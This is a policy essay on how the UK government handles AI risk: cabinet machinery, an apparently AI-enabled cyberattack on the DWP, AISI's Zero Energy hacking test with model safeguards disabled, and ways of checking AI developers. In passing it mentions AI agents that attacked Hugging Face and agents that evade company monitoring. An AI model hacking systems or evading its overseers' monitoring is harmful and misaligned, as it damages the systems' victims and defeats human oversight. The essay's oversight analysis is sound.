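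She accepted that the department had struggled for influence when it was new. Her most telling evidence is that the Digital Service found it hard to change other departments even when it was part of the Cabinet Office, so being close to the prime minister evidently did not give it enough influence.

However, Dunlop did not consider that the new arrangement may be better at getting bad news to Burnham in a shock. Burnham read AISI's warning out to MPs only a day after he received it. If the warning had gone through a science secretary first, it might have taken longer to reach him and been toned down. The old department was probably better at the slow work of getting public bodies to use AI well. Dunlop's recommendation that Burnham demand clearer responsibilities applies under either arrangement.

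The reorganisation also reduced ministerial experience. All eight Cabinet Office ministers changed in July, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*, although one of them, Dan Jarvis, had served there until June. The Institute expected a large turnover in the department closest to the prime minister, but AISI still moved to the Cabinet Office just as its ministers changed.

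Officials can make up for inexperienced ministers if they know the subject. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, written under Starmer, singled out AI policy as a field where an official with deep knowledge and contacts inside the leading companies will see what needs to change sooner than a language model would. It suggested recruiting more people from outside the civil service because they bring such contacts. It also warned that junior officials learn a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, work they now hand to AI. If the government saves time this way, in five years it could have fewer people who can tell whether a company's account of its model makes sense.

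Some dangers are also handled outside the centre of government. Misinformation is now the culture department's responsibility, and Burnham's guardrails do not mention it. In an earlier comment on AI, the Institute for Government listed misinformation among at least five areas in which the country needed to become more resilient. It doubted that digital tools would always detect convincing fakes, and wanted people of all ages to learn how to judge what they see. The Treasury would need to respond within minutes to a fake video of a bank's chief executive announcing the bank's collapse, which is another reason to put the culture secretary on the committee and to agree beforehand who would speak.

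### Emergencies and risk planning

Cabinet committees are too slow for the first hours of a crisis, so the government uses COBR, a system of emergency meetings named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or another senior minister usually chairs, and the other attendees depend on the event. After a cyberattack, they might include the department under attack, the National Cyber Security Centre and the police. They share what they know, decide what to do next and meet again, sometimes the same day.

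The AI committee could complement COBR by agreeing in advance who has the authority to disconnect a model from public services, who calls the developer and which services get spare staff first. COBR would then apply those decisions in an emergency instead of having to make them on the spot. The government has not said whether the committee will do this work.

Some of the work may already belong to the National Security Council's sub-committee on resilience, which existed under Starmer. Resilience here means the country's ability to withstand emergencies and recover from them. The UK government's *Cabinet Committee List* from May gave the sub-committee the task of overseeing "implementation and delivery of resilience matters". The science secretary had a seat, but Burnham has since abolished that post. The work and pensions secretary had no seat but could attend when the agenda required it.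 If Burnham has kept the sub-committee, he needs to decide who takes the science secretary's seat, and the attack on the DWP is a good argument for giving the work and pensions secretary one too.

The government also keeps a National Risk Register, a public list of the emergencies it plans for, with estimates of how likely and how damaging each would be. In 2023 the register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does its damage gradually. That was reasonable at the time, but AISI's warning is about something faster. Planners tend not to run exercises or write emergency plans for chronic risks as they do for floods and power cuts.

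Ministers also have emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. When an event threatens serious damage, they can make temporary regulations, which lapse after 30 days at most, though ministers can then make new ones. The Act's list of harms to people's welfare includes loss of life, homelessness and disruption to health services, communications or supplies of money, food or energy, but not unemployment. An attack that stopped benefit payments could qualify.

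A jump in AI capabilities would probably not qualify either, at least until it had hurt someone. It is also unlikely to prompt a COBR meeting, because no department would be asking for help. Somebody would have to decide that the emergency had begun, and AISI is the obvious candidate. Burnham could give AISI's directors a standing right to call ministers together, and require them to use it if they made any of a short list of findings, perhaps including proof that a company's agents had evaded its monitoring for several days.

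Losing access to foreign AI is a more immediate planning problem because it has already happened. *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, which Manthorpe wrote when Burnham was about to take office, refers to the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act.

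In Britain such a cut-off would involve at least three departments. The Foreign Office would talk to Washington, Reynolds's department would hear from businesses that had lost a service, and the Cabinet Office would need to know which public bodies relied on the model. The government should do this last task beforehand. The AI Taskforce could keep a register of which services depend on which supplier, and what each service would use instead.

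### A rapid loss of office jobs

Mass redundancies would test the government differently because each department would see only part of what was happening. Suppose large employers began handing office work to AI in January and continued all year.

Reynolds's department might learn of job losses first, because an employer planning 20 or more redundancies at one site must usually notify the department's Insolvency Service at least 30 days before the first dismissal. HM Revenue and Customs would see people leaving company payrolls, and early estimates for January normally come out in February. The headline unemployment rate is slower because it covers three months at a time. The figure for January to March would appear in mid-May.

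The DWP would be slow to notice office workers losing their jobs. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people out of work, generally excludes households with more than £16,000 in savings, and a partner's wages reduce it. Many of these workers would live on their savings or redundancy pay for months before they appeared in the Universal Credit figures, and by then the first to lose their jobs would have been looking for work for half a year.

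Companies can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. The first sign would then be a fall in vacancies, especially for young people. Sasjkia Otto of the Fabian Society, a left-wing think tank, wrote in *The government must act now to ensure the AI transition benefits everybody* that since the end of 2022 unemployment has risen by nearly half a million, vacancies have fallen by more than a third and the redundancy rate has almost doubled. On average 70 graduates compete for each entry-level role.

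These figures do not show that AI is responsible. Interest rates and employers' costs also rose over the period, and either could make companies hire less. This uncertainty is a problem for ministers because the right response depends on the cause. If high interest rates have cut hiring, many of the jobs will return when rates fall, but they may not return if AI now does the work.

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) found that the evidence did "not yet provide clear answers" to many of the questions most important for policy. It described a new AI and Future of Work Unit, which is meant to collect better data and bring together departments and outside experts. The unit is the closest thing Britain has to an early-warning system for jobs. Starmer had closed the Future of Work Committee two months before the unit arrived,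 so officials were studying AI's effect on jobs without a committee of ministers dedicated to it. The July fact sheet on the reorganisation did not specify where the unit would go.

It is also unclear who would decide. The DWP runs benefits and jobcentres, and Starmer gave it responsibility for adult skills in 2025. The Treasury would have to find the money. If Burnham has kept the Growth and Living Standards Committee, which the chancellor jointly chaired, its remit is wide enough to cover the problem. The AI committee could also take it on. Either committee would do, provided that ministers choose one before the redundancies start.

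The government also has to manage a conflict between adopting AI quickly and protecting workers. It wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, as Powell (2026) noted in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*. She argued that if AI is strong enough to transform the economy, it is strong enough to disrupt the labour market, and that ministers have to face both. The AI Taskforce exists to speed up adoption, so the job of warning that adoption is going too fast for workers probably belongs to the DWP or the Treasury.

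Existing plans are mostly about skills. Starmer's government aimed to give 10 million workers basic training in AI by 2030. This could help an accountant who keeps her job and has to use new software. It would do much less for one whose employer no longer needs accountants, because she needs an income while she retrains and some idea of what work to train for.

Carsten Jung, who writes on AI for the think tank IPPR, told PoliticsHome that he thought "transitionary shocks" were quite likely, and that market signals often reach workers too late for them to choose the right training. He said that without government guidance, things might eventually turn out well, but the period in between could be "quite brutal for some people". IPPR's *Acceleration is not a strategy* (April 2026) listed a forthcoming paper by Jung on a "pandemic preparedness approach" to labour market disruption.

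The pandemic showed that a chancellor with the prime minister's support can act quickly, without waiting for an annual Budget. The Treasury announced the furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and opened it to claims a month later. The scheme paid 80% of a worker's wages, up to £2,500 a month.

But furlough kept people attached to jobs that were expected to return. Paying an employer to keep staff whose work AI has taken over would only postpone their dismissal, at public expense. A scheme for an AI shock would have to support the worker instead, probably through a temporary income tied to retraining. Officials would need to decide in advance who qualifies, since an employer can easily blame AI for redundancies it would have made anyway. The simplest solution may be to trigger the scheme when redundancies in an occupation pass a set level, whatever their cause.

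If 300,000 office workers lost their jobs and each received the furlough maximum for six months, the payments would cost £4.5 billion, excluding training. That is nine times what the latest Budget added for testing frontier AI and defending against cyberattacks. Only the Treasury can commit that much money, so the chancellor's seat matters more than any other on the committee, whose members Burnham has yet to name.

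## Protecting public systems from AI-assisted attacks

Any scheme to support people who lose their jobs to AI would probably pay them through the DWP. At the end of November, an attack on its systems stopped millions of people who already depend on the department from logging in to its online services. Four days after the attack became known, Burnham cited it to MPs as a reason the country needs better defences.

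### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The DWP detected the intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Shortly after eight the next morning, the DWP (2026) announced that it had itself taken some online services offline as a precaution. Disconnecting a system stops an intruder from using it to reach other systems, but it also shuts out legitimate users. On Saturday the department confirmed that the attack was deliberate.

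People lost access to the websites for the state pension, Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), citing The Independent, reported that 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online journals. Claimants use the journal to report changes and to show that they are looking for work, which is often a condition of the benefit. Faisal's *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (2026) reported that the shutdown also disrupted new claims and Tell Us Once, a service for reporting a death to several public bodies at once.

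The DWP, which makes about 2.5 million payments a day, said regular payments continued as normal. But some claimants reported missed or late payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*. Both accounts could be true, because a pensioner who gets the same amount every month does not need the website, whereas someone who lost a job that Friday could not claim online. The department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines, one for every 14,000 Universal Credit claimants. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* covers how to backdate a new claim, avoid a sanction (a cut in benefit for breaking its conditions) and spot scams that exploit the disruption.

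Universal Credit came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, but the pension and Personal Independence Payment services stayed offline, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a summary of press coverage. Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, reported the DWP's warning that access might come and go at first.

The DWP's most important job is paying people, and payments mostly continued. That counts in the department's favour, although nobody outside government knows whether its engineers had kept the payment systems separate or the attackers never reached them. It is too early to say that personal data is safe. According to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), the department found "no evidence of customer data loss", but some of the affected systems held personal data.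 Investigators can take weeks to work out what an intruder copied.

### Whether the attackers used AI

In a single answer to MPs, Burnham first said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", then said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office was more cautious, saying that the evidence "suggested" AI was used and that investigations were continuing. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attackers had used AI tools. As Martin pointed out, the government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. It has also not explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

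An attack's speed is some evidence that AI was used. Two days before the DWP detected the attack, the NCSC described software it calls "agentic offensive frameworks", in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Security teams originally built such software to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from each failure at once and cost little to run. If the DWP's records show that an intruder tried hundreds of routes in a few minutes and changed its approach after every failure, it is reasonable to infer that the intruder used AI.

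Speed alone is weaker evidence of AI use, because hackers have used automated scanners for decades. Traces of a known framework would be more convincing. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The government's investigators have a plausible suspicion about the DWP, but outsiders cannot check it yet because the government has published no evidence of this kind.

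Whether a person or a program found a weakness may not matter much to the engineers repairing the DWP's systems, because the repair is the same. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Ministers might cite the attack as a reason to regulate frontier AI companies. But the NCSC attributed the rise in such attacks largely to the frameworks, combined with cheap open models or with access to commercial ones bought from illegal resellers. Stricter customer checks could hinder the resellers, but not a criminal who has already downloaded an open model.

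### What a count of reports can show

Burnham told MPs that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If so, November's total was more than six times the monthly average for that period. Without the underlying numbers, the rise could be from an average of two reports a month to 13, or from 200 to 1,300.

The NCSC receives a report of an AI-assisted attack only if the victim notices the attack, concludes that AI played a part and decides to report it. Suppose that attackers used AI 100 times a month from May to October, and that victims recognised and reported one case in ten. The NCSC would have received 60 reports in those six months. If there were 200 attacks in November and victims reported a third of them, it would have received about 67 reports that month, more than in the previous six months combined, although attacks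 had only doubled.

Victims may well have become better at recognising AI, since the NCSC and the press discussed these tools widely in November. Some coverage, including in The Straits Times, gave the figure as a number of attacks rather than reports. The count could also be too low. Today's frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future ones may be designed to hide better, in which case reports could fall even as the danger grew.

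Other evidence suggests that the rise is at least partly real. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said on 3 November they had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In October the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, recorded its second-highest monthly number of cyber incidents in five years. *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the total was 52% above the previous high of the past 18 months.

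The regulator's figure is useful because it covers cyber incidents in general, so nobody has to decide whether AI was involved. It shows a much smaller rise than Burnham's, in one sector and a month earlier. Neither figure measures harm. A failed attempt on a parish council and the attack on the DWP could each add one to the NCSC's count.

### How AISI's strongest test went

On 1 December, the day after Burnham's hearing, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly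 defended network until April.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs and needed about five hours. AISI put the median cost of a run at $168. At that price, attempts on 100 networks would cost about $17,000, so money would hardly limit an attacker who had such a model without its safeguards.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models for hacking, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A bank with a security team on duty all night is a harder target than Zero Energy was, but a small council may not be, because probably nobody is watching its network in the early hours of a Sunday.

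In November the NCSC stressed that organisations needed to do the basics well, but a week later two models in AISI's test had repeatedly broken into a network where the basics were better than in many real organisations. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* called this a step change, and Constantin reported the agency's view that organisations must reassess their resilience now. Doing the basics well would have stopped most of the attacks the NCSC has seen so far, but AISI's test gives reason to doubt that it will always be enough. Public bodies also need people who can spot an intruder quickly, and a way to keep essential services going after they disconnect the network. The DWP managed both to some extent in November.

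### Old systems and missing staff

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thinks AI allows attackers to find and exploit on a huge scale weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long", but has not invented new ways to attack Britain. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. The criticism covers companies as well as government, but auditors have found much the same in Whitehall.

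The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in January 2025 that departments were using at least 228 "legacy" systems, old technology that is hard to maintain or no longer supported by its supplier. Independent reviewers had examined 58 critical systems and found significant gaps in their defences. One in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, and 70% of the specialists who design secure systems were on temporary contracts. These figures are almost two years old and may have improved, but old systems and staff shortages are slow to fix.

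AI makes each problem worse. When a researcher finds a flaw in a modern system, the supplier normally issues a correction, called a patch, and the customer installs it. An unsupported system gets no patch, so a flaw found with AI today may still be there in five years. The department can put barriers around the system or replace it, but replacing a system that calculates people's pensions is expensive and risky.

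Systems that suppliers still support need staff to check that patches don't break anything before installing them. Horne said that big suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. If a team can handle 200 patches a month and suppliers issue 300, it falls behind by 100 a month, and attackers can study each published patch to learn what it fixes. The team can deal with the most dangerous flaws first, but AI makes it easier for attackers to try to exploit the rest.

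Martin reported that in January, when the government launched its Government Cyber Action Plan, it said that its previous target of protecting every government organisation against known weaknesses by 2030 was impossible, and that its approach over many years had failed. The admission was useful because departments can plan better around a date they might meet. It also means that some public systems will remain open to familiar attacks into the next decade, unless the timetable changes again.

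### The reviews, the bill and the money

Burnham began his response with an urgent investigation into the cause of the incident. The NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps departments respond to attacks, were already working on the incident with the DWP. Burnham set no deadline for the investigation and didn't say who leads it, and Martin found it unclear how it differs from the government's normal response to an attack. The investigation should establish how the attackers got in and whether they used AI, but it can't show whether other departments have the same weakness.

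The DWP has to lead the next step, an expert-led review to identify lessons for the rest of government. Its staff know the systems best, which is a good reason to involve them, but they also have an interest in blaming an exceptionally clever attack rather than a delayed repair. The review will be more credible if the experts come from outside the department and can publish their findings, apart from details that would help another attacker. The government has not announced the experts or a date.

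Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, is to commission the promised review of every department's cyber defences, but the review still has no date. The 58 systems in the audit office's report came from the first year of a scheme that examines departments in some depth. A rapid review of all of government will have to rely more on what departments report about themselves. It could still produce something valuable, such as a single list of the most dangerous old systems, with an official responsible for each and a date for its repair or replacement. The AI Cabinet Committee could then decide who pays for the work.

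The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will take longer to have an effect. Besides introducing the 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, it would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Companies that neglect their defences would face higher fines. The department that introduced the bill in November 2025 no longer exists. The government says it "will pass" the bill, but the Prime Minister's Office gave no date and did not name a responsible minister.

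The bill would not cover the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which lost its websites in November. The government plans an amendment, but this would only commit it to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

The Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million. Suppose a third of the new money went to schools, hospitals and councils, and the rest to AI testing and AI-powered defences. England alone has roughly 24,000 schools, 200 NHS trusts and 300 councils, so an equal split would give each about £6,800. That might pay for a security check, but it would not replace an old system or hire anyone for long. The government would probably get more protection by running defences centrally for all of them.

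The share for AI-powered defences is something of a gamble. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. Spending on them now may help them mature, but in the meantime a department with vacant posts might gain more security by filling those posts.

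The National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December, after repeated delays. The government calls it a "generational upgrade" that will protect businesses and the public. It is separate from January's plan for government itself and mainly concerns the wider economy, so it may contain little for the DWP. A reader could judge the plan by whether it gives named organisations money, and deadlines that can be checked in a year's time.

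### An attack on a hospital's IT supplier

In August 2022, attackers reached hospitals through a supplier. They broke into Advanced, an IT company that works for the NHS, through an account without multi-factor authentication, the extra login step that most banks now require.

Suppose a similar company handles test results for ten hospitals. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, one of its engineers discovers that an intruder is using an administrator's account. The company now has 24 hours to report the attack. If the intruder works as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test, it could control the whole network by 7 a.m. At 8 a.m. the company disconnects its systems, so doctors can no longer open test results and the hospitals start to postpone operations. The hospitals also have to report the attack because they provide an essential service, and their 24 hours begin when they learn of it.

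The company must send a first report to its regulator and the NCSC by 2 a.m. on Wednesday. This can be brief, because the company may not know much yet. The hospitals' reports are due by 8 a.m. As introduced, the bill also requires a full report on the attack and its effects within 72 hours, which gives the company until 2 a.m. on Friday. The company must tell customers who are likely to be harmed as soon as it reasonably can, but the bill sets no deadline in hours for this, and the hospitals in this example found out when their screens went blank.

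The first report would arrive 19 hours after an attack this fast had finished, too late to help these ten hospitals. The NCSC could still use it to warn other suppliers with the same software, but an attacker with AI agents might have reached several of them by then. That is a reason to shorten the deadline, although the same few engineers would have to write the report and stop the attack.

If an intruder broke into the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the bill would set no deadline for reporting the attack. If the attack put personal data at risk, data protection law would normally give the department 72 hours to tell the regulator. Any other reporting would depend on the government's internal rules, which no outside regulator would enforce. By contrast, an IT company that managed systems for the DWP would probably have to report an attack within 24 hours.

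A legal deadline would have made little difference in November, since the DWP was already working with the NCSC by the next morning. Outside inspection before the attack might have helped more. The government admitted in January that years of trying to improve its own security had failed, which makes it hard to accept the usual argument for leaving departments out of such laws, that ministers can simply order them to improve. The other usual argument, that fining a department only moves public money around, is fair.

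### Advice to households

When Narayan recommended a second bank account, he told BBC Radio 4 that he already had two. If an attack or a technical failure disabled one bank, a customer could still buy food with a card from the other. Narayan added that British banks were among the best protected in the world, but that "each of us has to take a degree of responsibility", as Woollacott reported.

*UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Downing Street described the advice as Narayan's personal view. But Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority, had also suggested that people ask themselves whether they have more than one account. When the AI minister and the head of the financial regulator give the same advice, calling it a personal view leaves people unsure whether to follow it.

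LHV Bank, part of an Estonian group, pointed out that many British banking brands share an owner and IT systems, so one failure could lock a customer with two accounts out of both. The bank suggested checking whether the two brands share a banking licence, choosing cards from different networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, and keeping some money in the second account, according to Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026), which quoted The Guardian. LHV might gain customers if people followed this advice, but the advice is sensible anyway.

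The advice is least useful to the people the November attack affected most. Someone on Universal Credit may have no money to put in a second account, which would not help anyway if the DWP could not process their claim. These claimants need the DWP to have a fallback, such as enough trained staff to take claims by phone and a way to make emergency payments while the website is down.

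## Getting information from AI companies and checking it

AISI could run its hardest cyber test on two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, only because OpenAI allowed it. No British law requires a developer to show a model to officials. American and Chinese firms build the majority of the most advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

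### Why Britain depends on foreign companies

The first sign that a model is dangerous usually appears inside the company that trained it. The company has the test results and the logs of what its AI agents did, often months before anyone outside can use the model. Officials who wait for a victim to complain will find out only after the harm has happened.

Sometimes the company doesn't know about an incident either. OpenAI learned of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, so a duty to report incidents could not have produced an earlier warning unless OpenAI had also monitored its agents better. In a September letter (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Byrne's committee later listed the lack of mandatory incident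 reporting among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

Britain also needs access to the models themselves, and the US government has a growing say in who gets it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A British bank that wanted to use a new model to search its own software for flaws might have to wait for an American official's approval while its American competitors were already using the model.

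Open models are a partial fallback because nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But both are Chinese, so a government that relied on them would still depend on a foreign supplier.

Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Its headquarters are in London, where British authorities can reach its staff and offices, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American and has to consider what the US government wants.

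### How AISI gets access

AISI negotiates access with each developer. Companies let it test some models before release for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. It tells them what it finds, and they decide what to fix and whether to delay the release. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its budget is about $80 million a year, judging by ABC News' comparison with its American counterpart. The staff are probably AISI's best bargaining asset, because companies benefit when skilled outsiders find a flaw before criminals do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities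 this way and attracting top specialists despite paying less than the private sector.

The arrangement broke down in September. On the 24th, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Burnham had announced his AI defence partnership with the United States that week. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, reported that the White House made the request because it wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes a blunter explanation, "because they're American companies".

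Washington may not have been the only obstacle. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model to AISI.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House reversed its request in October, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. Washington had only made a request, but this had overridden AISI's agreements and interrupted sharing for 17 days. METR had only ten working days to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, so a company could have launched a model during the interruption without AISI having examined it.

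### Whether AISI is still fit for purpose

The episode started an argument about the institute's future. On 23 October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

AISI's defenders can point out that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that several of them use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models. AISI's lack of power may also help it, because a company might show an early, badly behaved model to researchers who will help repair it, but hide the same model from an inspector who could fine the company.

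That works only while the company wants help. Byrne's committee praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The last problem is arguably the most serious, because it would remain even if AISI had perfect access.

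Cavanaugh and Camilleri, by contrast, thought AISI could no longer take early access for granted and should develop other work. It could help British firms that test AI to become trusted suppliers, for example by setting requirements for testing models in critical infrastructure. It could also lead research on verification and on ways to identify and trace AI agents. They warned against overstretching its technical staff.

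Those jobs are worth doing, but ministers wouldn't learn from any of them what an unreleased model can do. AISI seems fit for its original purpose of understanding frontier AI. Placing experts inside the companies, as Burnham suggested, would be a bigger job. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would need 24 people between them if AISI placed six in each, as many as METR has at Anthropic. That is up to a quarter of AISI's technical staff.

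### What company leaders told Burnham and the public

Burnham also gets information from the people who run the companies. Besides his calls with Amodei and Hassabis, he planned one with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told MPs that what he had picked up "from some in that world was that intervention is needed", according to Byrne's transcript.

A prime minister should take such calls, and an executive who asks for intervention is admitting something most executives would not. But "intervention" could mean almost anything, including rules that suit the companies asking for them. Burnham also learns from a call only what the executive knows and chooses to mention.

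The companies responded warmly in public but differed in how much they committed to. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Amodei published an essay on the day of the hearing, proposing that the law require independent audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies. This goes further than Burnham, who only asks for independent checks in his third guardrail. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted companies to prove that their safeguards work before their models pass each new capability threshold. Developers would then bear the burden of proof, but they would still need to agree on who judges the proof.

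Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". He supported the principle of human control but made no specific commitment on transparency for Google DeepMind. The proposals that VandeHei and Allen listed also left out quick public reporting of incidents, the part of the second guardrail that would embarrass companies most often.

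David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had already called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He also argued that a firm that makes many small custom models can't afford to have them all audited, while a large company with one family of models can. The objection has some merit, but a rule could exempt small models unless tests showed that they had dangerous abilities. Safety campaigners would want the rule to cover those dangerous models, since people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

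People with less interest in defending American industry also suspected the companies' motives. In September, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A good way to test that suspicion is to examine which evaluators the companies choose and the contracts they sign with them.

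### Ways to check a developer

The simplest check is to read the company's own risk reports. These are useful, but the company chooses the evidence and the wording. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". One problem was a staff survey about how people used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence of overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

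Anthropic's August report shows how a public version can leave out important information from the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's own warning threshold is a factor of two, so a minister would most have wanted to know that the company thought it plausible it had already passed it.

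Testing before release lets outsiders take their own measurements, although often fewer than the word "testing" suggests. For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests over ten days, but these might not have revealed errors in Anthropic's scores. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

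Embedding people in the company solves part of this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications but can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

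OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four organisations are less likely than one to overlook the same problem, but an assessor with a fixed scope may have no right to follow a worrying finding into another part of the company.

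Legal inspection would change who makes these decisions. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot choose its regulator or end the inspection. In Britain, financial regulators can demand a bank's documents and appoint an outside expert to review the bank at the bank's expense, and destroying the evidence is a crime.

| Method | Who selects the evaluator | What the evaluator sees | Who may redact | Who may publish |
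|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | The company, if it wants a review | The report, sometimes the private version | The company | The company |
| Test before release (METR on Mythos 5.1) | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Ten working days with the model, plus company data | Anthropic, which could edit the summary | Anthropic and METR, once both approve the text |
| Embedded team at Anthropic (October terms) | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Internal tools, documents and staff | Anthropic, in narrow categories | METR, with no company veto |
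| Embedded teams at OpenAI (November terms) | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessors, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| Legal inspection, as in banking | The regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | The regulator, under secrecy laws | The regulator, though it rarely does |

British law makes it a crime for financial regulators to disclose most of the confidential information they collect, so the public rarely reads what a bank's inspectors found. An AI inspectorate set up the same way could give ministers much better information than they have now while telling the public less than METR does.

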